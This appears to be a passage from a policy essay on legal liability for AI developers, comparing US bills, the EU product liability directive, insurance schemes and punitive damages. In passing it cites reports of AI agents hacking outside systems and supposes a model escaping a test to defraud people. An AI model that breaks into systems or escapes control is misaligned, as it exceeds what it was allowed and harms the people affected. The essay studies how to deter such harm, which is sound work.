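| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | How much care a developer must take |
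| Product liability | The product was defective or lacked adequate warnings | Whether an AI model is a product |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is very risky even when a company does it carefully | Whether developing AI belongs in this category |
| Employer's liability | An employee caused the harm while working for the company | Whether an AI agent counts as an employee |

Negligence is hard to prove when the developer holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested a model. Ramakrishnan suggests in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that courts should let some cases reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness, such as when a model does something that closely resembles a crime. Until courts accept that idea, victims have to find out what the developer did wrong.

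Product liability could help plaintiffs, because they would only have to show that the model was defective. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let such a claim proceed against a chatbot developer, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. That ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

Under California's AB 316, a company can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own, as JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains. The company can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault.

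Harm from an AI system often involves someone other than the developer. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent built on another company's model, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers. The developer trained the model, but the bank gave the agent its instructions and access. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents show who should pay in such a case. The main federal hacking law may not help either, because it requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an AI agent acting on its own, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

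The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety laws, says developers also use contracts to pass liability on to the businesses that buy access to their models. Such a contract cannot remove the claims of a bystander who never signed it. But it can require the bank in the example to repay whatever the developer has to pay the supplier, which gives the developer less reason to prevent the break-in.

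The Trump administration prefers these existing laws to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate." In March, the White House had urged Congress to override state laws on AI development, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Most tort law is state law, so the effect on injured people would depend on whether the override covered lawsuits as well as regulations.

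### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has already decided that software, including AI systems, can be a defective product. Its revised product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Rules from 1985 still cover older products.

Under the new rules, a company is liable if its defective product kills or injures someone, causes a medically recognized psychological injury, or damages private property or data. The injured person does not have to show that the company was careless. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect when the evidence suggests that one is likely but technical complexity makes it extremely difficult to prove.

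The directive also bars national laws from limiting what a company owes an injured person. The 1985 rules had let each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products, as long as the cap was at least 70 million ECU, the currency unit that preceded the euro.

The European directive does not cover businesses' own losses, so a power company whose network an AI agent damaged would need some other legal claim. A developer can also defend itself by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defense. That defense could matter a great deal for frontier models, because their developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

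### Proposals to protect developers and proposals to expose them

The table summarizes the main American proposals. Federal bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | Which harms | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of frontier models | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes | Safe harbor | In a state senate committee, April 2026 |
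| RISE Act | Developers of AI that professionals use | Errors in professional services | Safe harbor | Sent to a U.S. Senate committee, June 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Developers with an approved certificate | Personal injury and property damage | Safe harbor | Did not pass in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of any AI system, and some users | Harm from careless or defective design, poor warnings or broken promises | New right to sue | Sent to a U.S. Senate committee, September 2025 |
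| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking | Civil and criminal liability | Introduced by October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | Harm caused by agents | Strict liability | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| ARCH Act | Frontier AI developers | 100 or more deaths, or other catastrophes | Strict liability | Model text for state legislators, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier AI developers | Risk of catastrophe | Safety rules and audits | Introduced in the U.S. House, July 2026 |
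| Senate leaders' bill | Developers of the most advanced models | Risk of catastrophe | Duty of care, power to block models | Under negotiation, September 2026 |

The three protective bills are safe harbors, and none sets a dollar cap. A developer that meets the conditions of SB 3444 or the RISE Act would be fully immune from liability for the harms that bill covers.

### How the Illinois shield would work

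State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. According to PPC Land, the bill would probably apply to the largest American developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

The shield applies to what the bill calls critical harms, which must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result either from someone using the model to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield generally wouldn't apply to injuries from a chatbot's bad medical advice or to harm from smaller disasters.

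Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer keeps its liability protection if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website. The protocol must describe how the developer tests its models, what level of risk would make it act, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer may black out trade secrets. It can also comply by accepting the EU's safety requirements for the most powerful models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

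How much the bill limits victims' ability to sue depends on its recklessness condition. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model can help people make a deadly virus, and the developer releases it anyway. A court might well call that reckless, so the victims could still sue. But if the developer never ran a test that any careful company would have run, a court might find only negligence, and the bill would shield the developer. The bill therefore mostly helps developers that were careless but not reckless, along with careful ones that would otherwise face claims that don't require fault.

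The shield also works differently from a cap. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets and no debts carelessly releases a model that breaks into a power company's systems and destroys equipment. The table shows how much the power company could collect if it sued and won, assuming the developer has published the required documents.

| Damage | Current law | $1 billion cap | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
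| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $50 billion | Up to $10 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |

Under SB 3444, a careless developer could therefore owe $900 million for a smaller disaster and nothing for a larger one.

The bill creates no fund to compensate victims in place of the developer. The nuclear industry's insurance pools, by contrast, paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Illinois victims could still sue anyone else responsible, such as the person who misused the model, but a terrorist is unlikely to have the money to pay damages. The shield might not stop people in other states from suing under their own states' laws, since courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened.

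OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified in favor of the bill and argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements." The company also said that approaches like this reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). These reasons mostly concern safety and consistent rules, and they don't show why consistent rules would require immunity from lawsuits, because a state could require the same documents without limiting liability.

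Anthropic opposes the bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors stronger liability for developers, told Politico that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which also opposes the shield, said 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. The question he described did not mention the bill's conditions, so the poll is weak evidence of public opinion on this bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would encourage insurers to work out how large the risks are.

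The bill is unlikely to become law as written. In April 2026 Cunningham himself said it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief."

### Protection when professionals use AI

The RISE Act (*S. 2081*), which Republican U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would limit AI developers' liability for everyday mistakes. If a doctor used an AI product to read a scan and it missed a tumor, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, even if the developer had been careless. In a state that caps malpractice damages, the patient might be unable to collect full compensation.

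To qualify for immunity, a developer must publish a model specification and a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the product and the product's limits. It must also tell professionals how the product is known to fail. The developer may black out trade secrets only if they have nothing to do with safety, and it must explain each omission in writing. It has 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity only for harm that the missing update causes.

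The act would not protect a developer that was reckless or acted willfully, and victims could still sue under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Otherwise the act would override state claims across the country, which makes it broader than the Illinois bill in one respect. Its immunity attaches to the error, so it would seem to bar claims by third parties as well as by the professional's client. If the AI led a doctor to clear an unsafe driver, a pedestrian hit by that driver might have no claim against the developer.

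Lummis's bill justifies the immunity by citing legal uncertainty. According to its findings, unclear liability slows professionals' adoption of useful AI, and they cannot judge when to rely on a product unless they know its limits. This reasoning is strongest for harms that professionals can prevent by checking the AI's work, and weaker when they have no practical way to detect its mistakes.

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. As first drafted, it would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers, and it would have given certified developers a defense against claims for injury or property damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls the general approach a carrot, since companies get immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. How well such a scheme protects victims depends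 heavily on the certifiers. If developers choose and pay their own certifiers, lenient ones may attract more customers.

### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in the U.S. Senate as *S. 2937* (2025). It covers AI systems generally, not only frontier models. Injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue a developer in federal court for designing a product carelessly, giving inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition.

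The last of these claims is strict liability, but the victim must still show that the design was defective, usually by identifying a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. The victim does not need to identify an alternative if the design is unreasonable enough, or if the court infers a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This inference resembles Ramakrishnan's suggestion for negligence cases.

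Under the AI LEAD Act, following safety regulations would count in a developer's favor, but its product could still be found defective. Under SB 3444, by contrast, publishing the required documents would block a claim unless the developer was reckless or worse. The AI LEAD Act would also void contracts that unreasonably limit a developer's liability and would let states pass stronger protections.

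If a developer cannot pay, the act lets the victim collect from the business that deployed the AI, to the same extent as from the developer. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets sells a hospital a defective AI system that causes $50 million of harm. Under ordinary limited liability, the victims might collect only $5 million from the start-up and its owners. Under the act, they could pursue the hospital for the full amount. The hospital could try to recover from the start-up, but it would probably get little. Hospitals would have reason to ask whether a small supplier had enough insurance, much as suppliers of implant materials once did with implant makers.

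The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the *AI LEAD Act* argues that liability would encourage safe design without dictating how companies build their products. The American Association for Justice endorsed the act, which would bring business to the trial lawyers it represents.

A much longer draft by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, from March 2026, included similar claims. Developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post.

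Several proposals followed reports in 2026 that AI agents had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports Senator Hawley wanted to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill he introduced with Democratic Senator Chris Murphy covers both criminal and civil liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

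Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further in October 2026 with a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc writes that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Most of those third parties would be involuntary creditors.

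The strictest detailed proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill that state legislators could adopt. It would classify the development of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they had been careful. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths, injuries and property damage could build up over twelve months. The thresholds for deaths and property damage are almost the same as those at which Illinois's SB 3444 would protect even careless developers from liability.

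Victims could collect the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model. If a small company modified a large developer's model and could not pay, the large developer would have to pay unless its work was too remote from the harm. Developers that publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. Businesses and people who only use the model would face no liability under the ARCH Act, though other laws would still apply to them.

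The ARCH Act would also limit how far a developer can use a subsidiary to avoid liability. A parent company that manages the training or release of the model day to day would count as a developer and be liable itself. Passive investors would not count as developers, so ordinary shareholders would keep their limited liability. Like the *Bestfoods* rule, this may discourage parent companies from taking part in the subsidiary's safety decisions.

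The Future of Life Institute argues that victims should not have to prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. But neither the ARCH Act nor the AI LEAD Act would require developers to buy insurance, so a strictly liable developer could still be unable to pay damages.

Opponents of stricter rules worry mainly about competition. At the Senate hearing where Hawley promoted his bill, two other Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, warned against falling behind China. Roll Call does not report either senator estimating how much liability would slow American developers.

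### Safety bills that leave lawsuits to other laws

The FRONTIER Act is mainly meant to prevent disasters rather than compensate victims. Trahan introduced it with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. These developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an independent audit every year. Organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

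The department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The rules would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model with less computing power, unless it had another model above the thresholds.

The FRONTIER Act would create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. That description does not mention claims for damages. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on an earlier draft lists civil penalties and injunctions as the means of enforcement. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so injured people would still depend mostly on tort law. Published plans and audits might help them show what a developer knew and whether it had kept its promises.

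The FRONTIER Act could also end the Illinois shield. SB 3444 would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act's plans and audits would probably qualify. *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026) reports that on September 1 Trahan was still urging a House committee to take up the act.

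Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text by mid-September.

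The wording of that override could matter more to victims than the new duty. Blackburn's draft would expressly preserve common law, the judge-made rules that include most tort law, while the RISE Act would override state claims within its scope. If the senators copied Blackburn's approach, people harmed by AI could keep their existing claims and perhaps cite the new duty as evidence of what a careful developer should do. If the override also covered tort claims and victims had no right to enforce the duty, only the government could enforce it.

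## Does the evidence carry over to frontier AI?

Limiting liability has raised investment or brought back products under fairly specific conditions. Pension funds avoided Canada's income trusts until the provinces protected unitholders. DuPont left the implant market because a sale worth a few cents could bring years of lawsuits. If frontier AI developers are in a similar position, those results support protecting them. If they aren't, a better comparison may be the factories that polluted more after *Bestfoods* without producing more.

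### Is money scarce?

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public in the US. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that the company has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It also reported a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to accounting. Notes it had issued to investors rose in value along with its stock, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

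OpenAI raised about $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Its valuation was $300 billion in March 2025, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study of whether insurers could make AI developers more careful. The valuation quadrupled in 20 months while American law on who pays for harm from AI remained unsettled.

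However, investors have become more cautious. The Chinese news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and now expects at most $20 billion. OpenAI has also postponed selling shares to the public. The site attributes the change to a sharp fall in AI stocks and worries about the industry's capital spending. Liability protection would not directly address either problem. Anthropic could also run short of cash, since it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times the cash it holds.

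Even with so much money available, investment in AI could be too low if the technology's benefits to the public far exceed what developers can charge for. But the Canadian reform seems to have worked by bringing in investors whom liability had kept away, and there is little sign that liability is deterring investors in AI. A shield for AI developers would act more like a subsidy, making shares worth somewhat more to people already willing to buy them.

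Smaller developers may be in a different position. Trout lists 2025 revenue of under $10 million for the start-up Imbue and about $30 million for the French developer Mistral. Liability might well discourage their investors, but the Illinois bill's thresholds would exclude many small developers.

### Who has agreed to the risk?

Anthropic's shareholders have the same limited liability as those of any ordinary corporation, so AI investors already have whatever benefits that rule brought. The rule also limits what victims can collect. Trout counts Elon Musk's fortune, then about $374 billion, among the reasons Musk's company xAI could probably pay a very large claim. But victims could not reach that fortune unless a court pierced the corporate veil or Musk chose to put more money into the company.

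Investors also receive plenty of warning. Anthropic tells them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor who finds this alarming can pay less for the shares or buy none. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company tells the public little about the risks to everyone else.

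Some of Anthropic's business partners have negotiated uncapped indemnities, which are promises by the company to cover their losses without limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Ordinary users may formally accept a risk without being able to judge it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) gives the example of a man whose airline owes him $50 for a canceled flight. A lawyer would cost him $500 and an AI legal adviser $10, so the AI looks like a good deal even if its advice is sometimes poor. But a court may penalize him for citing cases that the AI invented. If he doesn't know this, he may sue when he would have done better not to. Many providers of these services have users waive their right to sue the provider.

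Bystanders have no contract with the developer. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have heard of the developer. Chakravorti wants a second prospectus that covers the hidden costs to the public. That would inform bystanders, but like the neighbors of a chemical plant, they could not charge for the risk, so evidence that lenders adjust their interest rates doesn't apply to them.

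### Could developers pay for a disaster?

Trout asks whether each large developer could pay an unexpected $20 billion claim, which he estimates is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they clearly could. In 2025 he thought such a claim would bankrupt many of the start-ups and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic now holds more than $120 billion in cash. If a larger disaster bankrupted Anthropic, its computing suppliers might have claims on the same money as the victims.

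Insurance would add little. Anthropic warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Trout expects existing policies to pay for most small accidents, such as faulty advice or copyright claims. But they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and each limits the payout per claim.

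To see how a shield interacts with these limits, suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, no debts and no insurance. The table shows how much victims could collect, in billions of dollars, if the developer were liable.

| Harm | Collected under limited liability | Collected under a full shield | Extra loss to victims from the shield | Extra loss as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
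| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 500 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10% |

If a developer with $50 billion in assets causes $5 billion of harm, the shield removes the whole payment. If it causes $500 billion of harm, limited liability already leaves $450 billion unpaid, so the shield removes only the remaining $50 billion. As a share of the harm, the shield's protection is therefore greatest when the developer could have paid in full.

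The same is true of the incentive to be careful. Suppose a precaution would remove a 0.1 percent chance of the harm, and the developer is strictly liable. If the harm is $5 billion, the precaution is worth $5 million on average to both society and the developer. If the harm is $500 billion, it is worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the developer. With the shield, the precaution would save the developer nothing in damages in either case. The shield therefore removes a larger incentive in the second case, but in the first it removes one that matched the precaution's full value to society.

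Trout objects that calculations like these leave out most of what a company can lose. A developer also cares about its future profits and reputation, which for OpenAI may be worth far more than the assets on its books. He guesses that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share affects their decisions more.

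That is only an intuition, but it weakens the arguments both for and against shields. If developers hardly respond to the threat of paying damages, a shield would harm safety less than the table suggests. It would also do little to speed up innovation, because liability is not holding developers back much.

### Have lawsuits delayed any models?

When implant suppliers left, researchers could measure the drop in patents. Nobody appears to have documented a frontier model that a developer delayed or abandoned for fear of lawsuits. Anthropic tells investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model when its evaluations or monitoring show that more testing is needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again).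 Should we be worried?* The request suggests that Anthropic delayed training because of safety concerns.

Fear of liability might still be one reason developers test so much. But if that testing delays a release because it catches a dangerous flaw, liability is working as intended. To show that liability holds back innovation, researchers would have to find safe and useful models that the fear of lawsuits kept off the market, and developers rarely explain such decisions in public.

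Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount. The settlement is about 1 percent of the cash Anthropic now holds and has not visibly slowed the company, which has kept raising money and releasing models. But copyright claims are easier to predict than catastrophes, so this is weak evidence about how developers respond to larger risks.

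The worry is more convincing for developers that release a model's weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately and often remove its safeguards, so the developer usually cannot monitor how people use it. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any liability rule would in practice be strict liability for these developers, because a company that keeps its weights private can always take more precautions.

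That goes a little too far, since negligence requires only reasonable care, and a court could find that the benefits of an open release justified the risk. But open developers may earn little or nothing from people who download a model for free, so, as with the implant suppliers, even a small risk of expensive lawsuits could make them stop releasing models openly. DuPont's legal costs over implants were more than four times Imbue's yearly revenue in 2025.

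Open-weight developers also differ from DuPont because they designed the product that causes the harm. Releasing the weights is the last safety decision they fully control, and a shield would remove the liability that makes them consider the risks before release.

### The best case for protection

Ball's proposal is more careful than the Illinois bill. Lawmakers would set up a commission to license private organizations, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met the standards would be immune from tort claims over harm that others cause by misusing their models.

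A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for instance if the model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. If a private organization ignored violations, the commission could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball hopes this would stop developers from choosing the most lenient organization.

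His main argument is that AI will be a platform on which most other activity depends. If someone uses the phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. He asks whether, if she sells the water, she should be liable forever for everything that anyone does with intelligence. Courts usually limit liability to harm that a company could foresee, but almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence.

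The comparison is a strong argument against unlimited responsibility for everything users do. But the owner of the spring cannot make the water useless to a murderer, whereas developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people trying to get around the refusals. Ball's list of useful safeguards includes both measures, and he says only developers could take primary responsibility for them.

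Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the law already holds nuclear operators liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Ball replies that platform providers are among the most heavily regulated companies in the country, and that certification would serve the same purpose for AI. His analogy therefore supports exchanging liability for stronger regulation than the Illinois bill would require.

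Liability was useful in medicine partly because surgeons who feared malpractice claims bought safer devices, which gave inventors a reason to design them. Misuse also weakens this effect for AI, because criminals who misuse a model want fewer safeguards. Their demand will not replace the incentive that a liability shield removes, although banks and hospitals that buy AI products may still insist on safety.

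Ball's argument about legal uncertainty has better evidence. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts produce few precedents, and juries can award very different sums for similar harms. He fears that one bad ruling could delay the American industry for months while China catches up. Uncertainty can drive companies out of a market even when they would win in court, as it did with the implant suppliers. But implants were a trivial part of those suppliers' business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have far more reason to stay because AI is their main business.

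Lawmakers could also reduce the uncertainty without granting immunity. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts already consider voluntary safety standards when deciding what counts as reasonable care in negligence cases. But in a 1932 case that they cite, a court held a tugboat's owner liable for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. So a developer that follows clear standards would have a strong defense, but a court could still find that it left out a cheap and obvious precaution.

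Ball adds that lawyers sue whoever has the most money. In 2025 a Chinese start-up, Monica AI, released an agent called Manus that ran partly on an Anthropic model. If a business had harmed someone with Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed. This is a problem, and courts can partly solve it by dividing responsibility among the companies involved. Under Ball's safe harbor, a victim who could not collect from a foreign start-up might collect nothing.

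He also reports that only about half of the money that companies pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal vaccine program. That is a good reason to replace lawsuits with a compensation fund like the vaccine program's. Ball's plan has no such fund, so it would save legal costs partly by leaving some victims unpaid.

The best economic reason to help developers is still that they cannot capture all the benefits of their work. Trout gives the clear example of safety research, which is expensive at the start and then helps competitors who did not pay for it. He concludes that developers do too little of it, while the race for customers pushes them to spend heavily on new capabilities. A liability shield would protect a company equally whether or not it did safety research, unless the shield's conditions required it. Grants could pay for the research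 directly.

### Making developers insure

An insured company has less reason to prevent accidents because it won't have to pay for them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers can more than make up for this if they charge riskier companies more, inspect them, refuse to cover careless ones and pay for safety research. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he may have a stake in the idea, although the company did not fund his paper.

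Trout recommends that governments require cover only for catastrophes, because insurance and market pressure already deal with most smaller accidents. He wants a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, because competing insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned and that covered no one else, since it would then be insuring itself.

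A $20 billion policy would matter most for smaller developers. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets causes $5 billion of harm. With the policy, victims collect the full amount instead of a fifth. If the developer with $50 billion causes $500 billion of harm, the same policy raises what victims collect from $50 billion to $70 billion, which still leaves 86 percent of the loss uncompensated. Trout suggests elsewhere that governments could cover larger disasters and charge each developer according to its risk. They could spend the premiums on safety, so the scheme would work much like a tax on risk.

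Pricing the insurance is the hardest part. Economists have struggled to estimate the odds of a reactor meltdown even after decades of experience, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Amir and colleagues propose a simpler scheme for AI legal services, in which providers whose products make fewer mistakes pay lower premiums. That could work because such mistakes are common enough for insurers to estimate their rate. Insurers of frontier models would have to rely on test results and inspections instead.

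Developers could also promise to pay for one another's disasters, as reactor owners do. If five companies each pledged $20 billion, victims could draw on $100 billion on top of the responsible company's own money. Unlike the nuclear fund, an AI fund could charge more to companies whose models had more dangerous abilities or weaker safeguards. Members would also have reason to monitor one another. Ball warns, though, that sharing safety information directly could create antitrust problems, so they might need an independent body to act as an intermediary.

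A fund with five members spreads risk less well than one with 95 reactors. Trout also expects that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. The other members might then struggle to raise money just when their payments were due, so they should set aside at least part of that money beforehand.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil, the law professor who opposes the Illinois shield, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter developers from risking the worst catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage. He proposes that courts charge developers for that risk earlier, when a similar but smaller accident shows that they took it, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

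Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 percent chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.01 percent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $51 million, with $1 million from the accident and $50 million from the catastrophe. If the developer has $50 billion and is strictly liable, it expects to pay only $6 million. Nobody could collect the other $45 million, because the developer could cover only a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe.

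A court could recover the expected harm that the developer could not pay for by adding $4.5 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens. That accident has a 1 percent chance, so the punitive damages would add $45 million to the developer's expected payment, raising it to the full $51 million. In general, the punitive damages equal the expected harm that the developer could not pay for, divided by the probability of the smaller accident. The developer would then have the right incentive to guard against a disaster that it could never pay for.

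Courts would find this hard. They normally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but the award in the example is 45 times. A judge or jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Even a rough estimate might improve on ordinary compensation, which covers only the smaller accident and so in effect treats that chance as zero.

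The method also fails if the developer cannot pay the punitive damages. A start-up with $1 billion would go bankrupt before paying $4.5 billion, so Weil's approach works best for rich developers or alongside compulsory insurance. According to Trout, Weil would have the insurer pay only after the company had used up its own assets, so that the company's own money was always at risk.

### What would a safe harbor have to check?

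Liability rewards a developer for any precaution a court would consider reasonable, including one no regulator has thought of, while a safe harbor rewards only the precautions its conditions cover. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 billion of harm, and a $10 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $25 million of harm on average, so courts would expect a careful developer to take it. The table compares a negligence rule without protection with three kinds of protection, two of them milder versions that Ball himself suggests.

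| Rule | Expected payment if the developer skips the precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no protection | $50 million | Yes |
| Safe harbor only for harm below $500 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Courts presume care, but victims disprove it in 40% of cases | $20 million | Yes |
| Full safe harbor | Nothing | Only if the conditions require it |

Ball's milder versions would keep much of the incentive. But if victims could disprove the presumption in only 10 percent of cases, the expected payment would fall to $5 million and the developer would skip the precaution. Ball's $500 million threshold would limit the cost of everyday lawsuits by protecting developers from claims over smaller harms, while keeping them liable for the larger harms that matter most to safety. The Illinois bill would do the reverse, protecting developers from claims over larger harms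 but not smaller ones.

With a full safe harbor, almost all the pressure on developers to be careful has to come from the harbor's conditions. Published documents would be a weak test of whether developers meet them. In 1928, the accounts of banks with limited liability looked about as safe as those of banks with double liability, but the limited-liability banks got into trouble more often in the Depression. Two developers could likewise publish similar safety plans while one of them ran its tests carelessly. A useful check would have an outsider repeat some of the dangerous-capability tests and try to break the safeguards.

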